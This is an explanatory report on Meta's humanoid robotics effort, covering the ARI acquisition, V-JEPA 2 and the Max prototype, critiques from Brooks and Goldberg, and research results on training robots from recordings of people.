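The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot foundation model that learns by imitation.

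| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The results are good for a robot in an unfamiliar room, and they support the idea that video can supply most of the training data and robots only a little. The training used more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. Still, 20 attempts per task is a small sample, and the robot did much better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, which is odd because grasping is the first half of the same job. The exact set-up of each test probably made a large difference.

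The method was also slow. Each move took about 16 seconds to plan, so an 18-move attempt to pick up and place an object took nearly five minutes. For these longer tasks, the researchers had to supply extra photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup. They also had to try different camera positions to find one that worked well, because the model had to work out from the image alone which direction was left. People at home would probably not want to photograph a clean kitchen before a robot could start tidying it.

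Like the model that Yang and colleagues trained, V-JEPA 2 uses people's behavior as a readily available source of knowledge. But it used ordinary video to learn how scenes change, not how to move a hand, and it learned about actions only from the robot arm. The approaches could be combined by having a policy suggest a few sensible movements for a world model to check, which would be much faster than starting from 800 random ones.

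### What Meta hired the ARI team to do

Meta wanted the team for model design, self-learning and robot control, including whole-body control, according to ICT Business' *Meta Acquires Startup Assured Robot Intelligence*. ARI wrote in its announcement that the team would "help bring personal superintelligence into the physical world". "Personal superintelligence" is Mark Zuckerberg's term for the AI that Meta hopes to give each of its users.

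Meta didn't explain how the parts of this job fit together, but V-JEPA 2's limits suggest what was missing. Model design would include deciding how a robot should understand instructions, so that someone could tell it to "put the cup away" instead of showing it a photograph of the goal, and whether it should plan, copy or do both. Control has to turn the model's output into motor commands, and V-JEPA 2's 16 seconds per action is too slow for a hand holding a slippery glass. V-JEPA 2 also didn't improve with practice. A robot that learned from its own attempts could, in principle, get better at grasping boxes after enough failures, as Pinto's early robots did.

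The arms in the V-JEPA 2 tests were fixed in place, so they never had to keep their balance. To go from an arm on a table to a humanoid in a kitchen, Meta would also need whole-body control, the subject of much of Cheng's research.

MSL has also been recruiting people with similar skills. Meta's advert for a *Research Engineer, Robotics* in the division lists learning from demonstration, reinforcement learning, dexterous manipulation and "action-conditioned world models" among the relevant fields. V-JEPA 2 became a model of this last kind in its second stage of training. The division seems not to have committed to a single approach.

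### Who works on what

The ARI team belongs to MSL and works with the Studio, but it is less clear where the Studio itself belongs. SiliconANGLE describes it as part of MSL. However, Bosworth's memo placed the original robotics group in Reality Labs, and Digital Watch's *Meta pushes deeper into robotics with key hardware move* says the organization that runs Meta's augmented- and virtual-reality products is developing Metabot, with MSL as a collaborator. Bloomberg Law and Quartz both describe the ARI team as joining MSL and then working with the Studio, which suggests the Studio is not part of MSL.

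Reality Labs is therefore the more likely home, although a reorganization could have moved the Studio before the sale. The confusion is understandable because MSL and Reality Labs are separate but increasingly intertwined, and MSL has a hardware team, according to Index.vn's retelling of Business Insider's report.

| Group | Part of Meta | Work on robots |
|---|---|---|
| ARI team | MSL | Models, control and self-learning for humanoids |
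| Meta Robotics Studio | Probably Reality Labs | Humanoid hardware and software |
| Reality Labs Research | Reality Labs | Skilled robot hands and wearable sensors |
| Infra Robotics | Data-center operations | Robots that help run data centers |

Reality Labs Research, which is in a different division from the ARI team, could become important to the team's work. In June, seven weeks after the ARI deal, it advertised for an engineer to put learned policies on robots and connect those robots with "human wearable sensing systems" (Meta, *Research Engineer Robotics (Systems)*, 2026). The advert doesn't specify the sensors, but linking what a person wears to what a robot does is the central step in the founders' plan. If the two groups share their recordings, the ARI team will have a source of data it could hardly have built by itself; otherwise, Meta may end up paying for the same work twice.

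The groups are also spread out. The MSL advert is for a job in Menlo Park, and Meta's *System Specialist*, a Studio vacancy, is in Burlingame, about 15 miles up the San Francisco Peninsula. Meta also employs roboticists in Fremont, across the bay. Meta's *Robotics Manipulation Engineer* (2026) advertised a job there in April, but the job is with Infra Robotics, which automates work in data centers, so the advert doesn't confirm reports of a humanoid research site in the city.

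### Max

THE Journal's *Meta Pushes into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* (2026) notes that Meta had announced neither a consumer humanoid nor a date for one at the time of the ARI deal. Six months later, on October 31, The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push* cited people familiar with the project in describing a robot that Meta had built with Fourier, a Shanghai company that started out making rehabilitation robots.

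The prototype, known internally as Max, is about 1.5 meters tall and weighs about 48 kilograms, roughly the size of a 12-year-old. Its computer is Nvidia's Jetson Thor. Max has speakers in its chest, a screen for a face that can imitate human expressions, and five-fingered hands that can pick up small objects. In *Meta's reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Liu and Tao (2026) report that Meta's team traveled to China for the project and that Miller spent almost two months at Fourier's factory.

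The companies reportedly built Max in about three months. Employees saw it at an internal event in late August, according to PCWPlus' *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026). If the three months ended around then, construction started a few weeks after the ARI team arrived. That would be early enough for the team to have influenced the design, but it's unclear whether it did, or whether Max runs any of the team's software.

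Work on a second version, Max 2, began in September. It will have a new torso and better hands, along with a projector and more sensors to help it climb stairs. According to TMTPost's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*, mechanical changes to the hands are meant to make them more precise.

It is fairly certain that the project exists, since PCWPlus reports that Meta confirmed the collaboration. Meta stressed that it was for research and that the company had no plans to sell the robots. The measurements, the dates and Miller's stay in Shanghai still depend on The Information's unnamed sources. AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, and Fourier told the Global Times only that it would share any news through official channels.

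Max gives Bosworth's view of hardware some support. Meta could get a working humanoid body in about three months from a company that already made them, and there is no comparable shortcut to software that lets a robot handle a glass of water. However, most of the known changes in Max 2 are to hardware, including the hands, and better policies can't make up for fingers that are too clumsy to carry them out.

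The five-fingered hands are good news for the founders, since they suit the group's retargeting method much better than Bosworth's two-thumbed hand would have.

### A prototype for suppliers or a robot for sale?

Building Max is consistent with the supplier plan. The people who described that plan in 2025 expected Meta to build prototypes for testing even if it never sold a robot, and to work with existing manufacturers as soon as it could. Google did something similar with its early Nexus phones. Companies such as HTC and LG made them, and other manufacturers could see from them how Android was supposed to work.

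But several details are hard to explain if Meta only wants to supply other companies. The prototypes have a screen that smiles, which is of little use for testing whether a policy can load a dishwasher. TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China's Fourier* (2026) describes the prototypes as groundwork for a future consumer robot, and TMTPost reports that the final goal is a finished consumer product. Neither gives a launch date. Meta has said it won't sell "these machines", but it could keep the prototypes in the laboratory and still sell a later version.

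Bosworth's description of the robots' purpose seems to have changed too. In the 2025 memo, they were a way to make the most of Llama as a platform, and Meta wanted robotics researchers around the world to build on it. By the fall of 2026, according to TMTPost, Bosworth was telling colleagues that the humanoid would be the "physical embodiment" of Muse, Meta's AI agent for consumers. Meta let outsiders download Llama, while Quartz describes Muse Spark, the first language model from MSL, as proprietary. A humanoid built around Meta's own assistant sounds more like a Meta product than a component for other companies' products.

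Meta's recruitment in China is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Liu and Tao found a September advert for an engineer in Shanghai to develop robotics suppliers, and an October advert for a product design engineer at the Studio in Shenzhen. The second job's duties run from early design to mass production. A research project wouldn't need mass production, but a company planning to sell sensors or hand assemblies to robot makers would, so the adverts don't prove that Meta intends to sell whole robots.

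A Meta consumer robot looks more likely than it did in early 2025, and Meta may well try to sell its own robot while supplying software to other makers. Google does this with phones, selling the Pixel and supplying Android to competitors, but Android was already a standard when Google introduced the Pixel in 2016, and phone makers had few good alternatives. Meta has no such position in robotics. Unitree and Figure, which Meta approached in 2025, make their own humanoids and would have to decide whether to rely on software from a company that might soon compete with them.

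## The case against humanoids and against Meta's plan

Meta can sell humanoid robots, or license software for them, only if the robots become useful enough to buy. Some experienced roboticists think this is more than a decade away. They doubt that today's training methods will produce skilled hands, and some also doubt that a useful robot needs legs or fingers. Other critics are more worried about Meta itself, which has already lost a lot of money on another ambitious kind of hardware.

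### Why Brooks thinks video is the wrong data

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and started building humanoids at MIT in 1992. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he calls the idea that humanoids will take over people's manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

Humanoid companies hope to repeat what worked for speech, images and text, where developers collected huge amounts of data and let neural networks learn from it. Brooks objects that engineers in those fields already had good ways to capture the signal. Speech systems typically cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, building on what telephone engineers had learned about keeping compressed speech intelligible. Image networks keep neighboring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in an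 image, a design inspired by research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to record language.

Touch has no such history, and nobody has a standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else. A network trained on videos of hands therefore misses much of the information those hands were using.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Brooks also describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled several matches and took about four times as long, though her sight was unaffected.

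Brooks's example involves one person doing one task, and she did eventually light the match. She had also learned the skill with working fingertips. One of Brooks's readers pointed out in the comments that a robot which had never had a sense of touch might learn a different technique.

Brooks also thinks the companies are training robots to do the wrong thing. A policy maps the current observation to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He is less certain that learning itself is the wrong approach. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that this part of his argument might not hold up, but that he was confident the other two would hold for at least ten years.

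Figure, whose training plan Brooks quotes, argues, as ARI's founders do, that a humanlike body lets a robot learn directly from video of people. That argument explains how a robot could copy a movement, but not how it would know how hard to squeeze. Another of Brooks's readers had a better reply. Skeptics used to say that a program could never master language from text alone because it had no experience of the things words refer to, and language models proved them wrong. Enough video might make up for the missing sense of touch in the same way.

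Meta's own people are closer to Brooks on the importance of touch than Figure is. Bosworth has said that robot hands lack a "sensor loop", and Pinto wants robots that can feel. Brooks's objection is therefore a serious problem for a plan that relies on glasses recordings alone, but a smaller one if the ARI team adds touch data from robots. Neither side knows yet how many useful jobs a robot can do reliably with good vision and only a crude sense of touch.

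### How Goldberg gets 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned with the quantity of data. In a Science Robotics editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings.

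Goldberg doesn't give the inputs to the calculation, but it is easy to reproduce with plausible ones. Suppose that a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process. This is about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 200 words a minute without ever stopping, then

years = (15 trillion × 0.75) / (200 × 525,600) ≈ 107,000

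where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. A reader who was twice as fast would need half as long, so only the rough size of the number matters.

Goldberg then says that at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years. This figure is best read as a warning about the size of the gap, since companies can collect data faster by hiring more people. The 1,000 teleoperators imagined earlier would produce about 228 years of data annually and need about 440 years to collect 100,000 years of data. The 100,000 glasses wearers would need 24 years if every hour were usable, or 240 if a tenth were. A million wearers would need 2.4 years at best.

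So the founders have a good reply to Goldberg if recordings of people count as robot data, but he doubts that they do. He writes that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but that computers can't extract finger and object movements from it precisely enough. Headsets that track the wearer's hands avoid some of this problem but still don't record force. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg also said robots would probably need more data than language models do, because physical skills are more complex.

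That last point is only a guess, and the comparison could mislead in either direction. An hour of reading and an hour of camera images contain very different amounts of information, and much of the video may be repetitive. Robot developers can also start from models already trained on the web.

Goldberg proposes selling robots that do one job well and collecting data as they work. He has a commercial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages. Ambi gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. The company combines learning with conventional engineering, such as calculating the arm's path from geometry. Its data covers a narrow range of tasks, but Goldberg hopes companies can expand from one skill to similar ones.

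Goldberg agrees with the founders that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doesn't expect them within ten years. The missing measurement is how quickly a robot's success on unfamiliar tasks improves with more of each kind of data. If it improves quickly enough with recordings of people, developers won't need 100,000 years of data.

### Opinion during 2026

Brooks and Goldberg held to their views in 2026. In January, Goldberg repeated the argument in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, an interview with Jim Euchner (2026). The same month, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", although he allowed that it might improve markedly before then. In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks complained of "humanoid theater" filmed in homes with wide, clear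 walkways and no people. He still expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040.

Some humanoid makers have moved toward the skeptics' view, at least on timing. Brooks's January scorecard quotes a December Wall Street Journal story in which company leaders tried to calm expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer from the 1990s. He thought humanoids were the right idea but the technology wasn't ready.

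The disagreement was still wide in October. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia chief Jensen Huang forecast in January that humanoids would match human ability that year. It contrasts his view with those of two prominent doubters. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid, called the idea that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-author of V-JEPA 2, said none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

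The same article includes some evidence for the optimists. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model had nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task. A general agent has to combine known skills in new ways like this, but a customer would want it to finish the task.

### What happens when a large robot falls

Brooks's 2025 essay also raises a safety problem that better hands wouldn't solve. Today's humanoids stay upright by correcting themselves with powerful motors whenever they start to tip. If the correction fails, the legs may still be moving fast as the robot falls, and they can hit anyone nearby.

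People who have stood next to a small humanoid may find this hard to take seriously, but the danger grows much faster than the robot's height. If a designer doubles every length, the robot's volume, and so its mass, goes up 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times. Brooks uses this factor of eight for the energy too. It is probably too low for a fall, because a taller robot also has farther to drop. The energy released is

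E = m · g · h

where m is the mass, g is the strength of gravity (9.8 meters per second squared) and h is how far the center of mass drops. Doubling the robot's size multiplies m by 8 and h by 2, so E goes up 16 times.

| Robot | Height | Mass | Energy from the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small humanoid (assumed) | 0.9 m | 12 kg | about 50 joules |
| Max, Meta's prototype | 1.5 m | 48 kg | about 350 joules |
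| Full-size humanoid (assumed) | 1.8 m | 96 kg | about 850 joules |

These figures assume the center of mass starts halfway up and ends at floor level. They leave out the energy from the motors, which is Brooks's main worry. He advises people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size robot while it walks.

One response is to make robots lighter. Brooks noted in January that many manufacturers were doing so, but a light robot can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed. An emergency stop doesn't help much either. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot without power may fall over.

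A reader who appears to work for Agility replied to Brooks that his company was open about the risk and that barriers between robots and workers are normal in industry. He called 24 months a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting, which would mean late 2027. A household robot can't work behind a barrier, so Meta would need to show that a humanoid strong enough for housework can lose balance or power without seriously hurting someone within arm's reach.

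### Wheels, grippers and fixed arms

The simplest way to prevent falls is to leave out the legs. Brooks's current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he has also sold humanoids. His previous company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with a humanlike upper body and no legs. One of them ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, or about four years nonstop. When someone pressed the emergency stop, the motors acted as brakes to keep the arms from dropping suddenly. Rethink still went out of business in 2018, so making a robot stable doesn't guarantee a profit.

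Brooks makes a similar case against humanlike hands. Most robot hands still consist of two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Goldberg also thinks simpler grippers often outperform humanlike hands, according to the episode notes for The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010*.

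Companies can also change the objects robots handle instead of the robots. Many warehouses use suction cups, and shippers have adopted soft packages that the cups can pick up easily. This undercuts the argument that robots need a human shape because the world was built for people.

Figure's chief executive has answered that the alternative to millions of specialized machines is "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". The economics could work, at least for less common jobs. Suppose that a specialized machine costs $10,000 to build and $20 million to develop, while a humanoid costs $20,000, the lowest price Elon Musk has forecast for Tesla's. If N customers share the development cost, the specialized machine is cheaper when

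10,000 + 20,000,000 / N < 20,000

which means more than 2,000 customers. For a job that only 200 businesses need done, the specialized machine would cost $110,000, and the humanoid would win easily. But if the humanoid worked at half the speed and each customer needed two, the specialized machine would become cheaper at about 670 customers. The humanoid also has to be able to do the job.

But a general robot doesn't have to be a humanoid. Rogers reported in September 2026 that Google DeepMind is trying to run many kinds of robot with one model (*Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*). If that works, a customer could get general software on whatever body is cheapest. Legs would still make sense in homes with stairs, and Wang's point that wheeled bases take up too much floor space applies to small apartments. Nobody seems to have shown how much paid work or housework requires legs and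 five fingers and would be too expensive to rearrange for a simpler machine.

Brooks predicts that within 15 years, manufacturers will be making robots with wheels, grippers and up to three arms, and people will still call them "humanoids". Meta's software might still be useful on such robots, but the ARI founders would lose some of the benefit of copying a human body directly.

### Meta's lack of a product and its losses on virtual reality

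Even people who believe in humanoids may doubt that Meta will build a good one. The ARI deal brought Meta researchers but no robot that customers could order. Three days after the deal, Mossalgue (2026), in *Meta buys a humanoid brain*, called Meta's plans "still murky". Six months later, Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, described a household launch as far off. Meta has given no date or price.

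Even a convincing prototype might not mean a product is close. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argued in August 2026 that people confuse the pace of research with the much slower pace of adoption. He first attended a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, and robotaxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. But launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, a counterexample from his own scorecard that he hadn't expected.

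The factory output of other humanoid developers doesn't show whether their robots are useful. Mossalgue reports that 1X had opened a large factory and that Figure claimed it could build a robot every hour, or 8,760 a year if production never stopped. Outsiders can't easily check how useful the robots are because, as Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT for people to try. A video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

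Critics can also point to Reality Labs, the division where Bosworth first placed the robotics group. GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division* gives the division's operating loss for 2025. Fortune (2026) reports a loss of $4.03 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a total of about $80 billion since Meta began reporting the division's results separately in late 2020. Meta expected the division's 2026 losses to be similar to those of 2025, which would bring the total to roughly $95 billion by year's end. PhoneArena puts Meta's investment in the division at more than $100 billion, but that is a different measure from operating losses, which are reduced by sales.

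Meta got headsets and smart glasses for that money, but not the mass move into virtual reality it had hoped for. In January 2026, it closed three virtual-reality studios and laid off about a tenth of Reality Labs' staff. This is a fair reason to distrust Meta's forecasts about new kinds of hardware, especially since Bosworth has overseen both efforts.

It is weaker evidence that the ARI deal was a mistake, because robotics has probably accounted for very little of the loss so far. If each of the 100 engineers Meta planned to hire in 2025 cost $1 million a year, an assumed figure, together they would account for about half a percent of that year's loss. The ARI team also works in a different division.

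Meta's best defense is Bosworth's argument that robots can use some of the technology this money paid for. With Max, Meta can now test whether that technology makes a robot cheaper or more capable than one built from parts anyone can buy.

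## Whether robots can learn skills from recordings of people

If an hour of recorded human work taught a robot as much as an hour of teleoperation, a large company could close Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap. Pinto's and Wang's university groups spent much of 2025 testing how useful such recordings are, and larger teams followed in 2026. Their robots learned a good deal from the recordings, mostly on short tabletop tasks, but they also needed some teleoperated data for nearly all the harder tasks.

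The founders' papers are university research, in some cases with company co-authors, and ARI's own unpublished system may have worked quite differently.

### From a person's hand to a robot's

Pinto's experiments used Project Aria recording glasses, which Meta makes for researchers. The glasses have a color camera and extra cameras for tracking. If the wearer moves a cup from the counter to the dishwasher, for example, Meta's software estimates where their head and hands are at each moment.

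The wearer's head moves all the time. If it turns left while the hand stays still, the hand slides to the right in the picture, and a policy that copied the picture would move the robot's hand for no reason. So the software converts every position to the viewpoint of the first image:

p₀ = T₀⁻¹ · Tₜ · pₜ

pₜ is the hand's position relative to the camera at time *t*, and Tₜ is the camera's position and orientation in the room at that time. Multiplying the two gives the hand's position in the room. T₀⁻¹ then converts that position to the camera's first viewpoint, which serves as a fixed reference throughout the recording.

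The cup is harder to locate because a single camera shows its direction but not its distance. *EgoZero* (Liu, Adeniji and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinto's group, solves this by tracking points on each object as the wearer's head moves, then searching for the 3D position that best fits all the views. The method assumes nobody moves the object before the wearer picks it up.

Next comes retargeting. Yang and colleagues describe every hand, human or robot, with a standard computer model of the human hand in which 15 numbers set the pose of the fingers. To express a robot's recorded hand positions in these terms, they look for the pose that brings the model's fingertips closest to the robot's:

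L(Θ) = (1/5) · Σᵢ SmoothL1( J_pred(Θ)ᵢ , J_obs,ᵢ )

Θ (capital theta) stands for the 15 numbers. J_pred(Θ)ᵢ is where the model places fingertip *i* in that pose, and J_obs,ᵢ is where the robot's fingertip *i* was. SmoothL1 measures the gap between them. Its value grows with the square of a small gap but only in proportion to a large one, so one badly misplaced fingertip doesn't dominate the result. Σ and the 1/5 average the values over the five fingertips.

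This calculation runs from robot to human because the model learns to predict human hand poses. When the robot is operating, the small network described earlier turns those predictions into finger commands. Other groups convert human hand poses directly into robot poses. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) track 21 points on the human hand and search for the robot joint angles that best match them without bending any joint too far.

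A policy trained only on video of human arms may also work poorly when the camera shows a metal hand. One remedy is to edit the video. *HumanEgo* (2026) describes a system that replaces the wearer's arm with a virtual gripper, and *HuGe* (2026) lists masking the body as another option. Pinto's group instead gives the policy only 3D points on the fingers and objects, which look the same whether a person or a robot is moving them. Qiu and colleagues, in Wang's group, found that they could leave the human arms visible if the data was varied enough and they randomly changed the video's colors and sharpness during training.

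People also move faster than robots, so Qiu and colleagues slowed their human recordings by a factor of four to match the robot's speed. When they skipped this step, the robot switched unsteadily between human and robot speeds, and it picked up a box from an awkward position in one of ten attempts instead of four of ten.

After all this, training is ordinary imitation learning, with hand positions in place of motor commands.

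### Twenty minutes of glasses video

Liu and colleagues tried to do without robot data. For each of seven tasks, they recorded 100 demonstrations with the glasses, which took about 20 minutes. Several people made the recordings in two or three places, with tables of different heights. The robot was a single arm with a two-fingered gripper and an iPhone for a camera. The researchers recorded no data in the robot's workspace, but they had to measure where the phone was relative to the robot before each evaluation.

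For comparison, the researchers trained a simpler system that predicted only where to grasp an object and where to let go, then moved in a straight line between the two points.

| Task | EgoZero | Straight-line system |
|---|---|---|
| Open an oven door | 13/15 | 12/15 |
| Put bread on a plate | 11/15 | 0/15 |
| Sweep a board with a small broom | 9/15 | 0/15 |
| Erase a whiteboard | 11/15 | 0/15 |
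| Sort fruit into a bowl | 11/15 | 7/15 |
| Fold a towel | 10/15 | 10/15 |
| Insert a book in a shelf | 9/15 | 5/15 |
| All tasks | 74/105 | 34/105 |

A 70% success rate is impressive for 20 minutes of video per task and no robot data. The comparison also shows what the robot had to learn from people for each task. To fold the towel, it only had to know where to grip and where to release. But the straight-line system dragged the bread toward the plate instead of lifting it, so the path of the human hand mattered for that task.

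The method was fragile, however. A policy that used camera images instead of 3D points failed all 105 attempts. So did the full system when the researchers left out the random shifts and rotations of the training data, or when they used an off-the-shelf program to estimate distances. The hand positions were also off by 1 to 2 centimeters, which is accurate enough for handling a slice of bread but not for putting a key in a lock. And because the system located objects only at the start, it could not detect if the bread slipped.

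Six months later, Pinto's group tried a five-fingered hand. *Dexterity from Smart Lenses* (Guzey, Qi et al., 2025) used the second generation of Aria glasses, which can estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras. Every author except Pinto lists Meta as an affiliation, so Meta's researchers were working with him on this problem half a year before Meta bought his company.

They recorded 50 demonstrations per task wherever was convenient, which took about ten minutes. A person then did the task once in front of the robot's own cameras. This extra recording took less than a minute, but the robot depended on it:

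| Training data | Press a toaster lever | Pick up a toy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 recordings made elsewhere | 0% | 0% |
| One recording at the robot | 30% | 10% |
| Both, with the one used only to align the others | 0% | 10% |
| Both, with the one used only for training | 60% | 20% |
| Both, with the one used for alignment and training | 86% | 86% |

The zeros in the top row are a poor result for EgoZero, which Guzey and colleagues name as the closest earlier method. They suggest that EgoZero's original results depended on careful alignment. They aren't a failed replication, because this version used a different robot hand, had no printed marker for lining up the recordings, and tracked the objects continuously.

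The full system worked on nine tasks and handled new objects of a similar shape, but it struggled when the researchers replaced the toy with a packet of popcorn. When they raised the work surface, they had to record a new demonstration at each height, and even then the robot picked up the toy in only 13 of 30 attempts and wiped the surface in 18 of 30.

For a household robot, this would mean the owner had to show it each chore once, and perhaps again for each counter. That is far less work than teleoperation, and many people would probably accept it. But it isn't quite the founders' vision of a robot that learns from other people's lives and then works in a home it has never seen.

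### Adding people to robot data

Wang's group instead mixed recordings of people with teleoperated data from humanoids. Qiu and colleagues tested a humanoid on four tasks: passing a cup from hand to hand, two kinds of grasping, and pouring. In settings that closely resembled the robot's training data, adding the human recordings made little difference, raising the score from 42 to 49 out of 60. In unfamiliar settings, it raised the score from 59 to 101 out of 170, or from 35% to 59%.

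This is what the founders would hope for, because the human recordings had more varied backgrounds, objects and positions than the robot's. In one test, the teleoperators had placed a box in only two squares of a 3-by-3 grid. Adding human recordings, which covered many more positions, doubled the robot's success across the whole grid.

The comparison doesn't show that human recordings help more than an equal amount of extra teleoperation would, though, because the policy with human recordings had more data in total. The researchers did measure how long each kind of data takes to collect, including putting everything back for the next attempt. A pouring demonstration took 37 seconds by teleoperation and 5 seconds by hand. An hour of work yields about 96 robot demonstrations or 735 human ones.

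Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring what robot data is worth. They first trained a model on about 500,000 pairs of images and human hand movements, then on the teleoperated demonstrations mentioned earlier. All their robot tests were in simulation. In familiar surroundings, the success rates were:

| Training | Seven short tasks | Five long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human video only | 0% | 0% |
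| Human video and 50 robot demonstrations per task | 48% | 7% |
| Human video and 100 robot demonstrations per task | 78% | 46% |
| 100 robot demonstrations per task, no human video | 65% | 27% |

Human video clearly helped a model that also had 100 robot demonstrations per task. It helped even more in unfamiliar rooms, where it raised success on the long tasks from 11% to 29%. But the second and fourth rows weaken the case for replacing teleoperation. A model with all the human video and 50 robot demonstrations per task did worse than one with 100 demonstrations and no human video, so the second 50 demonstrations helped more than the entire human dataset.

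Those 1,200 demonstrations lasted between about 3 and 17 seconds each, so they add up to between one and six hours. A company could easily record that much for 12 tasks. For 10,000 tasks, it would need up to about 5,000 hours, plus the time spent resetting the scene.

The zeros in the top row may be due to inaccurate predictions. When the model predicted where a person's wrist would go over the next second, it was wrong by about 8 centimeters on average, roughly the width of a cup. Some of that error is unavoidable, because people can reach for things in many ways, but a robot that misses by 8 centimeters will fail to pick up most objects. Yang and colleagues also blame differences between human and robot bodies, cameras and appearance.

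The group's largest experiment, *In-N-On* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), came in November 2025. The researchers first trained on more than 1,000 hours of recordings "in the wild", which cover all kinds of activity and include over 100 hours from humanoids. They then trained on more than 20 hours of recordings of people doing the robot's exact task, mixed with robot demonstrations.

The researchers tested whether a robot could follow an instruction that appeared only in the human data, such as picking up a mustard bottle it had never handled. It succeeded in all 30 attempts. The same model trained without human data succeeded in 15 of 30, about what it would get by choosing between the two objects at random. In a burger-assembly task, the robot used tongs to pick up ingredients, such as mozzarella, that only people had handled in training. It succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts, compared with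 2 of 12 without human data. The researchers chose burgers partly because restaurant workers could, in principle, record the data during their shifts.

In these tests, the robot already knew how to grasp and only had to learn what to grasp. Cai and colleagues also tested whether it could learn a completely new behavior from human data, and concluded that it could not at the scale they had tried. With a single robot demonstration of two-handed pouring, it succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts. It usually grasped the first object but failed to grasp the second in 13 attempts.

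Part of the problem was that the model treated people and robots as separate subjects. The researchers trained a simple program to look at the model's internal signals and guess whether the input came from a human or a robot, and it was right every time. They then added a penalty that made the two harder to tell apart:

L_final = L_FM + λ · L_D

L_FM is the usual error in predicting actions. L_D measures how badly a second network tells humans from robots, and λ (lambda), set to 0.1, is the weight given to L_D. Training adjusts the second network to reduce L_D and the layers that process images and positions to increase it. With this addition, successful pours rose from 3 to 5 out of 20, too small a difference to mean much by itself.

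Across the founders' five papers, the need for robot data looks like this:

| Experiment | Robot | Recordings of people | Teleoperated data for the tested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Arm with a gripper | 100 per task | None |
| Guzey and colleagues | Arm with a five-fingered hand | 51 per task | None |
| Qiu and colleagues | Humanoid, legs not used | 26,824 | 1,552 demonstrations in the whole dataset |
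| Yang and colleagues | Simulated humanoid | About 500,000 image-action pairs | 100 demonstrations per task |
| Cai and colleagues | Two humanoids | Roughly 1,000 hours | Hundreds of demonstrations per task, but one for pouring |

The robots that needed no teleoperation were the least humanlike. The founders argue that a human shape makes human data easier to use, but Liu and colleagues got their 70% with a gripper on a single arm. Their result doesn't refute the argument, because their tasks were easier and the 3D points compensated for much of the difference between the human and robot bodies.

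The table also leaves out the robot data used to train π0, the Physical Intelligence foundation model that Cai and colleagues started with. π0 had already been trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. If human recordings help only models that have already learned from a lot of robot data, they can't replace teleoperation, although they could still reduce how much of it is needed.

### When human video starts to help

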